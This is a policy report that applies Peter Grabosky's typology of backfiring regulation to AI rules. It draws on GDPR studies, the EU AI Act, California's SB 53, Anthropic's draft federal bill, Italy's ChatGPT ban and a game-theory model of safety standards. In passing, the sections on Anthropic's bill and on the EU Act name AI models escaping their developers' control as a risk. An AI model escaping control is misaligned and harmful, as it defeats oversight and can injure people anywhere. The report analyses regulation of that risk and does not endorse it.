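# Peter Grabosky on regulation that backfires, and what his work implies for AI rules

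## How does regulation backfire, according to Grabosky?

Peter Grabosky is a political scientist and criminologist who studies why attempts to control crime and business misconduct go wrong. He is Professor Emeritus in the School of Regulation and Global Governance at the Australian National University, according to Policy Forum's *Peter Grabosky*. The university's *Prof Peter Grabosky* lists regulatory failure, computer crime and the use of non-governmental institutions to further public policy among his interests. From 1983 he spent most of two decades at the Australian Institute of Criminology. During that time he and the criminologist John Braithwaite wrote *Of Manners Gentle* (1986), a study of how Australian agencies enforced business law. Braithwaite later developed responsive regulation with Ian Ayres. Under this approach, a regulator first tries to persuade a firm to comply, and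 moves on to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence only if persuasion fails. Persuasion works partly because of the threat of these heavier penalties.

Grabosky published "Counterproductive Regulation" in the *International Journal of the Sociology of Law* in 1995. A companion chapter, *Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention* (1996), sets out his typology with examples from both crime prevention and business regulation. It covers measures that make the problem worse, or that do enough harm to cancel most of the good they do, but not measures that simply have no effect. This report calls a rule counterproductive if it meets either description.

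Opponents of AI rules often make similar complaints, arguing that the rules protect large firms, push development to other countries, or produce paperwork instead of safety. Grabosky's texts from the 1990s are not about AI, so the application of his categories to AI rules is this report's own. Other people's evidence supports it only where a source is named.

### Four ways to make things worse

Escalation occurs when a rule provokes more of the behaviour it targets, or a worse form of it. The usual cause is resentment. Grabosky borrows the criminologist Lawrence Sherman's idea that punishment produces defiance when the person punished thinks the process unfair, and extends it to firms. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan had argued in 1982 that "rulebook regulation", in which inspectors insist on the letter of every rule, tends to foster an organised culture of resistance among businesspeople.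 Toni Makkai and Braithwaite then found that in nursing homes, a deterrent stance by the regulator reduced compliance in some contexts. Emotional people were the most likely to react with defiance, especially if they saw the enforcement as a sign of mistrust or a challenge to their professionalism.

Regulators can also be too cooperative. Van der Heijden (2022) points out in *Regulatory failure*, a review of the academic literature, that firms facing an over-cooperative regulator learn how to get away with non-compliance. Responsive regulation is an attempt to avoid being either too harsh or too cooperative.

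Grabosky's best-documented case of escalation is the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which gave boys near Boston who were at risk of delinquency tutoring, counselling, health care and family support. Everyone involved praised it. Decades later, Joan McCord found that the participants were more likely to have offended than a control group, and that they also did worse on mortality, stress-related disease, mental illness and alcoholism. Few of the chapter's other examples have a control group, so most are weaker evidence.

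The most familiar way regulation backfires is displacement, in which the unwanted activity moves to another place, time, actor or method instead of stopping. Grabosky's regulatory examples are industries that migrate to countries with permissive rules, and new smokestacks that improve British air but cause acid rain that damages forests and lakes in Scandinavia. He gives no figures for the migration of industry and says only that observers often note it, although researchers can measure displacement and have done so for crime. He is more careful about the consequences of displacement. The activity may become more serious or harder to control, or it may harm people less able to bear it, as when better locks on new cars lead thieves to steal older, cheaper ones. Displacement may also be what the authorities wanted, if they aimed only to keep the trouble from happening while they were in charge.

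Creative adaptation is closely related to displacement. Those regulated find new ways round a rule and may become harder to regulate. Tax authorities close loopholes while a small industry looks for new ones. Strict enforcement of drug laws removes amateur dealers and so strengthens the market position of well-organised professionals, an observation Grabosky borrows from the sociologist Gary Marx. The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which van der Heijden discusses, is a later and purer example from business. The company adapted to the test by fitting its cars with a device that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators did not repeat the tests outside the laboratory.

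Over-deterrence occurs when a penalty or burden is so heavy that it discourages legitimate activity along with the harmful kind. Grabosky cites Anthony Downs's 1973 observation that strict enforcement of building codes, meant to protect the health and safety of poor tenants, led landlords to abandon their buildings and left a shortage of affordable housing. He also gives the example of employers who face severe penalties for hiring illegal immigrants. An employer who cannot easily tell who has valid papers can reduce the risk by not hiring from ethnic minorities at all, which leads to discrimination against immigrants in general. In both cases the regulated party acts rationally, but the response harms poor tenants or lawful job applicants.

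Harsh rules can also backfire when people are unwilling to enforce them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in "Paradoxes of the Regulatory State" (1990), argued that very strict standards may produce under-regulation, because officials are reluctant to enforce standards or trigger penalties they think too severe. (Another of his paradoxes is that strict rules for new products alone can raise total risk by keeping older, more dangerous ones in use.) Grabosky adds the example of English criminal law in earlier centuries, when many offences carried the death penalty but jurors and judges were hesitant to convict.

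In a note, Grabosky acknowledges that harsh penalties may result from a lack of will to enforce the law, rather than cause weak enforcement. Authorities who never intended to enforce a law can raise its penalties for show. He and Braithwaite had found relatively harsh penalties on the books of Australian business regulation and relatively gentle enforcement. This looks like Sunstein's paradox, but it does not by itself prove that severity was the problem.

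The last of the four outcomes, the perverse incentive, is a reward or penalty that gives people a reason to engage in the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a government offers manufacturers a rebate for handing in toxic waste. Unless the government sets the prices carefully, a firm can dilute its waste and claim for the larger volume, or make a toxic substance just to collect the rebate. The example, which Grabosky takes from Clifford Russell, is more a warning about design than a record of something that happened.

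Koichiro Ito and James Sallee later measured a case in Japan, where heavier cars faced laxer fuel-economy standards. They studied the market in 2014 and found that many cars weighed just enough to qualify for a looser standard. About 10% of cars carried extra weight only to qualify, according to EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. The added weight worked against the goal of saving fuel and made the cars more dangerous.

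Drawing on William Landes and Richard Posner, Grabosky argues that rewards for catching offenders have a similar weakness. Suppose an enforcer earns a reward R for reporting an offence, and the offender pays a penalty F. If R is smaller than F, a bribe anywhere between the two leaves both of them better off than a report would. With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 50, a bribe of 30 gives the enforcer 20 more than the reward and saves the offender 20. If R is larger than F, fabricating an offence is profitable, and two people who collude can split the difference. This matters for any scheme that relies on third parties to do part of a regulator's work, a subject Grabosky wrote about separately in the same years.

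### Causes and safeguards

Grabosky mentions, but sets aside, the cynical explanation that authorities may care more about looking active than about results, since someone else will probably have to deal with the results. He then gives three reasons regulation backfires when officials do want results.

The first cause Grabosky gives is bad science, which he thinks underlies most failures. Its most common form is overgeneralisation. An experiment in Minneapolis seemed to show that arresting men who assaulted their partners deterred them from doing it again, and advocates pressed for mandatory arrest elsewhere. Later work found that arrest made employed men less likely to reoffend and unemployed men more likely to. The average result from Minneapolis alone would not have revealed this difference. Planners also intervene at the wrong point in a causal chain, or forget that what they are changing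 is connected to other things.

Grabosky uses "bad planning" to mean mainly a failure to learn. Organisations remember their successes but hide their mistakes, whereas aviation and maritime safety improved because people in those fields studied accidents systematically and wrote the lessons into their rules. Planners also underestimate how long a programme must run or how intensive it must be.

Regulation can backfire through failed implementation, which includes shortages of money, poor coordination and weak oversight. When governments closed mental hospitals in the 1970s and 1980s without providing enough care outside them, the police, welfare and housing authorities were left to deal with the patients. Too little money can be worse than none, just as an insufficient course of antibiotics may aggravate an infection.

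Grabosky matched causes to outcomes in a table and called its hypotheses tentative. Van der Heijden's work offers a partial check on his list of causes. Van der Heijden coded 38 published case studies of regulatory failure for fourteen possible factors. Only three studies reported a single factor, and half reported four or more. Enforcement shortfalls appeared in 18 studies, design flaws in 16, and under-resourced regulators in 11, all of which fit Grabosky's scheme. Regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry bends the regulator to its own interests, appeared in 12 but has no heading among his three causes, an important omission for anyone applying the scheme to a powerful industry. The comparison is loose because van der Heijden's cases cover all kinds of regulatory failure, and many probably involve rules that did too little rather than rules that backfired.

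Grabosky's safeguards follow from the causes, and he describes them as principles derived largely from common sense. He says planners should learn how the system they want to change works and model the likely side effects before they act. He points to a feasibility study of supplying heroin to dependent users in Canberra as a good example. To anticipate displacement, Gabriele Bammer and her colleagues asked beforehand what the scheme would do to the illicit market and how to stop it from drawing in users from the rest of Australia.

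Grabosky says planners should then run a pilot, monitor it, and decide in advance what would make them stop. In the Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment, researchers withdrew police patrols from randomly chosen areas without telling residents. They tracked crime during the trial and planned to end it if crime rose unacceptably. Grabosky also wants an "institutionalized skeptic", someone whose permanent job is to ask hard questions about a programme its designers have become attached to.

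Grabosky admits that monitoring catches only harm that appears quickly, and the damage in the Cambridge-Somerville study took decades to show. Some later researchers have followed his advice to look for possible harm in advance. Morgan and Clarke (2006), in *Legislation and Unintended Consequences for Crime*, reviewed proposed legislation to identify provisions that might contribute to crime. Governments have done less to follow his advice on monitoring. Fewer than half of OECD member countries build clear benchmarks and performance indicators into new rules, according to the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness*, so most will have trouble finding out whether a rule has backfired.

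### "It will backfire" as an argument against everything

Grabosky's work is useful to people who dislike regulation, which is the main reason to be wary of it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1991 that opponents of reform have relied since the French Revolution on what he called the perversity thesis, the claim that any deliberate attempt to improve society worsens the condition it was meant to cure. The thesis is convenient because it lets critics endorse a goal, sincerely or not, and still oppose every step towards it.

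*From Invisible Hands to Perversity* (Faust, 2025) shows that the phrase "unintended consequences" is now used in much the same way in American politics. Up to the 1990s, it appeared in public statements in the US Congress fewer than a hundred times per two-year Congress. It appeared more than a thousand times in 2007–2008, and again in 2009–2010. Both parties used it, though Faust thinks conservatives and business representatives used it most consistently, against measures such as health reform and limits on credit card lending.

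She also points out that this usage is odd. When the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about unanticipated consequences in 1936, he meant results that people had not foreseen, and he insisted that these need not be bad. A lobbyist who warns of a bill's unintended consequences is predicting them in detail, and all of them are bad. Faust concludes that people who make this argument are often expressing a prior view about markets and the state in what looks like an empirical forecast.

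A determined critic can misuse Grabosky's typology to object to any proposal, because it lists ways regulation can go wrong without giving rates for any of them. The critic can argue that high penalties will deter honest firms or go unenforced, and that offenders will treat low ones as a cost of doing business. Since such objections are available against every possible rule, they are not evidence that a particular rule will backfire.

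Grabosky anticipated that his work could be read as a case against regulation, and he compared it to engineers' study of collapsed bridges, which helps them build stronger ones. He adds that evidence of harm from one programme does not show that the type of programme is harmful, since that programme may have been badly configured. His choice of cases supports him better than the comparison does, because some of them are failures of deregulation. Loosening a rule is also an intervention, and it can backfire by the same mechanisms. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration relaxed controls on small American savings institutions while insuring their deposits, which led to a wave of reckless investment and fraud.

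A burdensome rule may also do unexpected good. In a note to the complaint that regulation stifles innovation, Grabosky cites the business scholar Michael Porter, who argued that stringent regulation can push firms to innovate and so become more competitive. Economists have been sceptical, arguing that if such savings existed, firms would already have found them. *The Unbearable Lightness of Regulatory Costs* (2006) describes their reply, that there are no free lunches and no $20 bills on the sidewalk, as a pair of overused metaphors. Porter's claim therefore needs evidence case by case, as the perversity thesis does, but it establishes that whether a side effect will be good or bad is not known in advance.

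Hirschman made a similar reply to the thesis. He argued that a policy may have no perverse effects, perverse effects too small to offset its benefits, or effects better than anyone hoped, and that governments have a good chance of noticing harmful effects because they revise policies repeatedly. This assumes that somebody is monitoring the effects, and the OECD figure casts some doubt on that. Faust accepts that harmful side effects sometimes outweigh a policy's benefits, but says that the value of the argument depends largely on evidence about the particular policy in its context.

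Such evidence needs a point of comparison, but Van der Heijden notes that claims of failure typically lack an objective benchmark. When a regulator claims success, journalists and politicians ask whether the result is being compared with no regulation, lighter regulation or stricter regulation, but they often forget to ask this when somebody alleges failure.

Grabosky's definition of a counterproductive measure, as one whose harm offsets most of its benefits, implies a comparison that he does not write out:

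*net benefit = harm prevented − (harm moved + harm created)*

Harm prevented is how much the rule reduces the targeted harm among those it covers, compared with having no rule. Escalation and perverse incentives reduce this amount and can make it negative, and a penalty that nobody enforces leaves it near zero. Harm moved is the targeted harm that reappears in another place or by another method. It is counted at its new severity, so even a small amount of displaced activity can do more harm than it did before it moved. Harm created is damage of another kind, such as the lost housing in Downs's example.

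Suppose a rule removes 100 units of harm from the firms it covers, but 60 units reappear abroad and the rule does 30 units of new damage. The world is still 10 units better off, but the rule has lost most of its benefit and counts as counterproductive. If only 20 units reappear and the new damage is 10, the net benefit is 70 units. The rule then has side effects, as its critics say, but it does not backfire. Real harms can rarely be measured in common units, and for a new technology all three amounts may be guesses. Even so, an example of one firm that left the country, or one honest project that closed, shows only part of one of those amounts.

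## Do AI rules protect the largest AI companies from competition?

A rule can favour large companies because obeying it costs every firm about the same amount, which large firms can afford more easily. It can also favour them because they helped to write it. People who complain that AI rules protect incumbents, the firms already established in a market, often mean both, but the two claims need different evidence. A rule can ruin small firms even if no lobbyist influenced it, and a rule written by lobbyists may cost firms little.

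### The same bill for a small firm and a large one

In an invented example, a rule requires every AI developer to employ a compliance officer, run tests and write reports, which together cost $200,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $2 million, and 0.01% for a firm with revenue of $2 billion. If both had a 10% profit margin before the rule, the small firm loses its entire profit, while the large firm's profit falls from $200 million to $199.8 million. The small firm must then raise its prices, find investors who will cover the loss, or close. If it closes, some of its customers will probably go to the large firm.

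Real compliance costs usually include a part that grows with the business, since a firm with more products has more to test. If F is the fixed cost, R is revenue and v is the extra cost per dollar of revenue, then:

*compliance cost as a share of revenue = F/R + v*

Only the fixed cost as a share of revenue, F/R, favours large firms. If v, the share of revenue taken by costs that rise with size, is 1% in the example, the small firm pays 11% of its revenue and the large one 1.01%. A very expensive rule can therefore do little to protect incumbents if most of its cost rises with size.

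The closest parallel in Grabosky's work is Gary Marx's remark about drug enforcement driving out amateur dealers. In both cases, enforcement makes it more expensive to stay in the market, and those best able to bear the expense survive. But professional drug dealers survive by evading the law, whereas a large AI company may survive because it can afford to obey. Its larger market share may still lead to higher prices and fewer products, though these harms are not necessarily large enough to make the rule counterproductive. The parallel is closer if the largest companies also build the most dangerous systems, because the rule would then strengthen the companies that create the most risk.

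### What happened after the EU regulated personal data

The best measurements of how regulation affects competition come from a related field, data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers firms anywhere that handle the personal data of people in the EU, and it allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and similar services. They scanned more than 27,000 popular sites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the law took effect and about 15% fewer a week later.

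Sites were more likely to keep large vendors than small ones. Johnson and colleagues measured market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split evenly between two firms scores 5,000. The index for all vendors rose 17%, from 146 to 171, and the index for advertising vendors rose 25%. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell 6.2%.

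The websites chose which vendors to drop, so these numbers are not evidence that compliance costs drove small vendors out of business. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the websites may have favoured large vendors for offering a better product or less legal risk. If so, a small vendor can lose business to a large one even when it can afford to comply.

The effect may also have been short-lived. By the end of 2018, overall concentration was back to about its starting level, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. The later figures are hard to interpret because the industry was growing anyway and regulators issued few fines that year. The study has only one scan from before the law, and it has no control group because the law also affected many sites outside the EU. It therefore relies mainly on the change in the first week. It also has no price data, so it cannot show whether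 the remaining vendors charged more.

Sites with a small share of EU visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues conjecture that this is because the maximum fine depends on global revenue, so a site that earns little from Europe still risks a fine based on everything it earns. In Grabosky's terms, this could be over-deterrence.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied newcomers directly by following 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and launches fell by 47%. The apps that disappeared had made up only about 3.3% of usage, so their loss mattered little to most users.

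The fall in launches was more serious. Launches of apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as launches in general. Developers apparently cannot predict which apps will succeed, so rules that discourage weak apps also discourage many that would have succeeded. In the team's survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

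Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the missing apps. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and the critics say it then began its first large removal of outdated apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, over a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop.

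A strong objection to the finding about exits is that Google was at the time removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. Janßen and colleagues point out that apps requesting such data were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter. Exit rates were similar among developers inside and outside the EU, which would fit either a law with worldwide effects or a store-wide purge.

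The finding about new apps is better supported. The Oxford critics suggest that Google's stricter reviews and new search methods reduced launches, but Janßen and colleagues show that launches also fell by about half in Apple's store. Their data are fairly good evidence that the GDPR kept newcomers out. Janßen and colleagues did not measure whether the largest app companies gained as a result. Their estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps depends on a model of demand and leaves out any benefit from better privacy.

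### The EU AI Act has not yet had its test

The EU AI Act is the AI law most open to the fixed-cost complaint. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act's obligations for "high-risk" systems depend mainly on what a system is for. The high-risk uses include the administration of justice and decisions about access to education. A ten-person company that sells software for university admissions can therefore face the same kind of assessment as a multinational. Some concessions to small firms, such as simpler technical documentation and lower maximum fines, reduce the fixed cost but don't remove it.

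Nobody has been able to measure what it costs small firms to comply fully with these obligations, because they do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to a simplification package that moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would also have extended some of the concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

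Any figure for the cost to small firms is therefore still partly a forecast. The Act could already be discouraging new companies that expect to face it later, just as app launches began to fall before the GDPR took effect. The GDPR studies show that a broad digital rule can reduce entry and favour large suppliers, but they can't be used to estimate how large either effect would be for AI. The delay gives small firms more time to prepare, but they will still spend a larger share of their revenue on compliance than large firms once the obligations start.

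### Exempting small developers

California and New York address the complaint about fixed costs by setting thresholds for computing and revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The heaviest obligations, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have lighter obligations, including reporting critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to bring it closer to California's law and now uses the same thresholds.

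In the invented example, the firm with $2 million in revenue would now pay nothing unless it had trained a frontier model. The smallest firm with the full obligations would have revenue just above $500 million, so a bill of $200,000 would take about 0.04% of its revenue, and a bill of $5 million about 1%. In general, if obligations apply only to firms with revenue above T, a fixed cost F can't exceed F/T of a covered firm's revenue. The fixed-cost complaint is therefore weak against the main obligations in these two laws, whatever its merits against the EU's.

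After the GDPR, websites favored large suppliers. Thresholds do not stop AI customers from doing the same, and might even encourage it. If only the largest developers have to publish safety frameworks, a cautious business customer may see a published framework as a reason to buy from a large developer. No study has yet tested this for AI.

A threshold also gives firms a reason to stay on the side with laxer rules, as the Japanese carmakers in Ito and Sallee's study did by adding weight to their cars. According to the University of Chicago's account of the study, American fuel-economy standards follow a continuous curve instead of changing in steps, and carmakers can trade credits. SB 53's lighter obligations for smaller frontier developers work a little like an extra step, making the jump at $500 million smaller.

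AI developers are unlikely to hold down their revenue the way carmakers added weight. A firm near the limit that turned away 1% of its sales would lose $5 million in revenue to avoid compliance costs that might be much smaller. The computing threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer can stop training just short of it. If more computing power makes models more dangerous, stopping short partly serves the law's purpose, unlike the extra weight in Japanese cars. But developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing, so a model below the threshold may eventually be as dangerous as the models legislators meant to cover.

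The thresholds will therefore miss some dangerous developers. A specialised biology model might help someone design a pathogen even if its training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A company that has raised billions from investors but has no revenue yet would avoid the heaviest obligations, however capable its models were. Lowering the thresholds would catch more of these developers but also bring back the burden on small firms. Legislators could reduce this conflict by basing some obligations on what a model can do, but somebody would then have to pay for testing small developers' models to find out which ones qualify.

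### When companies help to write the rules

The other version of the complaint goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the industry it regulates. As Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) summarise his reasoning in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, a few firms have a great deal at stake in a rule while each member of the public has little, so the firms have more reason to influence it. If a rule is worth $100 million to one company and costs 100 million customers a dollar each, the company will hire lobbyists and the customers will probably not notice. This is called regulatory capture, and it can happen without corruption, since officials may depend on the industry's expertise or expect to work there later.

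Under Stigler's theory, a rule can favour companies in at least two ways. It can keep competitors out, or it can be lenient towards the companies it covers. Only the first protects large companies from competition, which matters in judging the AI bill that Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, circulated in the US Congress in 2026.

Politico published the confidential draft bill on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main provisions. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could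 suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models, and the companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress, one from each party, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving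 the model in use. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape control.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also said that the draft put ideas Anthropic had already published into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and left out some things the company wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). In June, the company had asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law to replace them (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). The critics argued that the October draft was not rigorous enough to justify replacing state laws.

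The episode fits Stigler's account of influence. A company with a great deal at stake wrote a detailed proposal for its own regulation, and critics found it lenient. But the episode is poor evidence that AI rules protect large companies from competition, because the complaints Stanciuc and Hashim describe are about weak limits on the companies covered, not costs for smaller rivals. The draft would also override state laws including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose heaviest obligations fall only on the largest developers. Overriding them would relieve those developers of a burden their small competitors do not have.

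The draft is also still a proposal, and capture is a claim about the rules that governments adopt. In this case organised groups spoke for the public, and their objections led the company to promise changes within days. If Congress adopts what these groups ask for, the fixed-cost problem may return in another form. Licensed evaluators who must meet strict standards would probably charge more than self-certified ones, and small developers could afford them less easily than Anthropic could, unless the law exempted small developers.

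## Do AI rules move risky development elsewhere?

A developer who wants to avoid a rule can move to a country that doesn't have it. Risky activity can also shift without anyone moving. The company that makes a model may leave safety work to the companies that adapt it, or a developer denied one technology may switch to another. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that AI rules based on risk categories give firms reasons to split up systems, shift functions across borders and pass risk to downstream users. The paper offers no data, so these effects are possibilities that still need to be checked.

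### Rules on building and rules on selling

Moving abroad helps a developer avoid a rule only if the rule depends on where the work happens. Suppose a country requires a licence to train large models in its data centres. A developer can rent computers in another country, train the same model there and sell it to customers at home. If the country instead requires a licence to sell the model, the developer needs one wherever it trains the model.

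The EU AI Act mainly regulates the sale and use of AI. Under *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Act applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to foreign providers and users of an AI system if the system's output "is used in the Union". The Act could therefore cover a Canadian agency that uses AI to rank job applicants for a German employer, even if the agency sells no software in Europe.

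The GDPR has a narrower reach. It covers firms outside the EU mainly when they offer something to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour (*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2*, 2024). The same article notes that an introductory recital in the AI Act refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 requires only that it be used there. The difference would matter to a firm whose customer sends results to Europe without telling the firm.

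Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company therefore gains little under this Act by moving its laboratory out of Europe, though it can avoid the Act by not serving Europe. Regulators may also struggle to collect a fine from a firm with no European offices or assets.

When a company stays out of Europe, Europeans are safer from some risks but not others. If a company does not offer its hiring software in Europe, the software can't treat European applicants unfairly. But a model that helps someone make a pathogen, or that escapes its developer's control, can harm Europeans even if nobody sold it there. The Act does not cover a foreign developer that uses such a model only internally and sends none of its output to the EU.

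### Products withheld from the EU

A company has a financial reason to withhold a product from the EU if it expects to earn less there than it would spend on compliance and possible fines. The research group GovAI found that companies had delayed or blocked 11% of advanced language model releases in Europe compared with the US, according to Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). GovAI attributes this to data protection rules, not the AI Act.

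Apple's delays involve another law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to open their systems to competitors. In June 2026 Apple announced that its next iPhone and iPad operating systems would launch in the EU without Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant. Apple complained that regulators had rejected all its proposals, and it gave no date for a European release, as Stan (2026) reports in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*.

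In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple announced that Europeans would still get the assistant on Macs and on its headset. The dispute was therefore about competitors' access to particular devices, not about whether the AI was safe. Apple also has a reason to blame the law, since disappointed customers may pressure regulators.

Apple had already postponed several features of iOS 18, an earlier iPhone operating system, in the EU for similar reasons. Some arrived months after their release elsewhere, and others were still missing in June 2026, according to *Siri AI Delayed Indefinitely in the EU for iOS 27* (Mitchell, 2026).

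These delays are poor evidence that rules drive development out of Europe, because a company can withhold a product without moving any of its engineers. Europeans lose the product's benefits and avoid some of its risks. In the net-harm test, the lost benefits count as harm created, and harm is moved only if the company sells more of the risky product elsewhere as a result. A European start-up that moved to the US would be better evidence for the complaint. But the AI Act's high-risk obligations do not apply yet, so any company that has left because of them left in anticipation.

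### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy provides a rare measurement of what people do when a regulator blocks an AI product they already use. On 1 April 2023 its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that the developer, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

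Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in Italian programmers' output after the ban with the change in Austria and France. This removes influences common to all three countries, such as the approach of Easter.

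Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the probability of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days, about half the average of 2.4%. The difference was gone by the following working days. Programmers who listed no organisation showed no clear effect.

Meanwhile, Italians looked for ways around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day and averaged 21 points above the expected level over the week. The number of people using unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers lost time finding ways to bypass the ban and then recovered.

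Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with one that weakens its main result. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they followed over 36,000 programmers, used broader measures of output and added Spain to the comparison. They found that the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, possibly because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. The drop by half in the earlier paper therefore applies to releases, which are rare, and not to programming in general.

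In a longer study, *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. They found that losing ChatGPT did reduce productivity, by 6.4%. Their checks suggest that VPNs and rival chatbots had little effect on this estimate, which would mean that many programmers did not find a good substitute.

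The two findings are compatible if some people bypassed the ban and others couldn't. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers. Also, people who search for a VPN are interested in using one but may not go on to do so. Those who got around the ban still gave their data to OpenAI and became harder for the Italian authority to protect. This is creative adaptation, but a month of it may be acceptable if the ban led OpenAI to handle personal data better. A permanent ban would have given more people time to learn the workaround.

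### Passing safety work down the supply chain

Often one company makes a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a use such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory to work out what happens when a regulator sets a safety standard for one or both companies. Their findings come from a mathematical model, not from observing how AI companies behave.

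The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the maker, the adapter or both. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the maker decides how safe to make the model, and finally the adapter decides how much safety to add. If either company pulls out, neither earns anything. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each extra unit of safety costs a company more than the one before.

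In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Let *m* be the safety level the maker reaches and *s* the final level. If the companies split the revenue equally, then:

*maker's profit = s/2 − m²*

*adapter's profit = s/2 − (s − m)²*

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, which reaches 0.5. Suppose the regulator requires the adapter, but not the maker, to ensure a final level of at least 0.49, slightly below what the companies already achieve. The maker can then add nothing, because the adapter will still find it just worthwhile to bring the product up to 0.49 alone. The maker saves its whole safety budget and loses almost no revenue.

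| Minimum standard | Maker's level | Final safety | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the maker, 1 for the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall from 0.5 to 0.49 is tiny, but a weaker standard can reduce safety more. With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the maker to stop investing, and safety falls to the level of the standard. At 0.4, the product is a fifth less safe than with no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some standard will backfire this way no matter how the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets some. A standard for the adapter cannot reduce safety if it is set at or above the unregulated level.

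Safety standards for both companies can make the product safer and raise both companies' profits. Each company pays for its own safety work but shares the resulting revenue, so both do less than would be best for them jointly. Promising to do more wouldn't solve this, because each company could gain by breaking its promise. If the maker raised its level to 0.5, the adapter would earn most by adding only 0.25, leaving the maker a profit of 0.125, less than it had at the start. A binding standard for both means neither can gain by cutting back. This could be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

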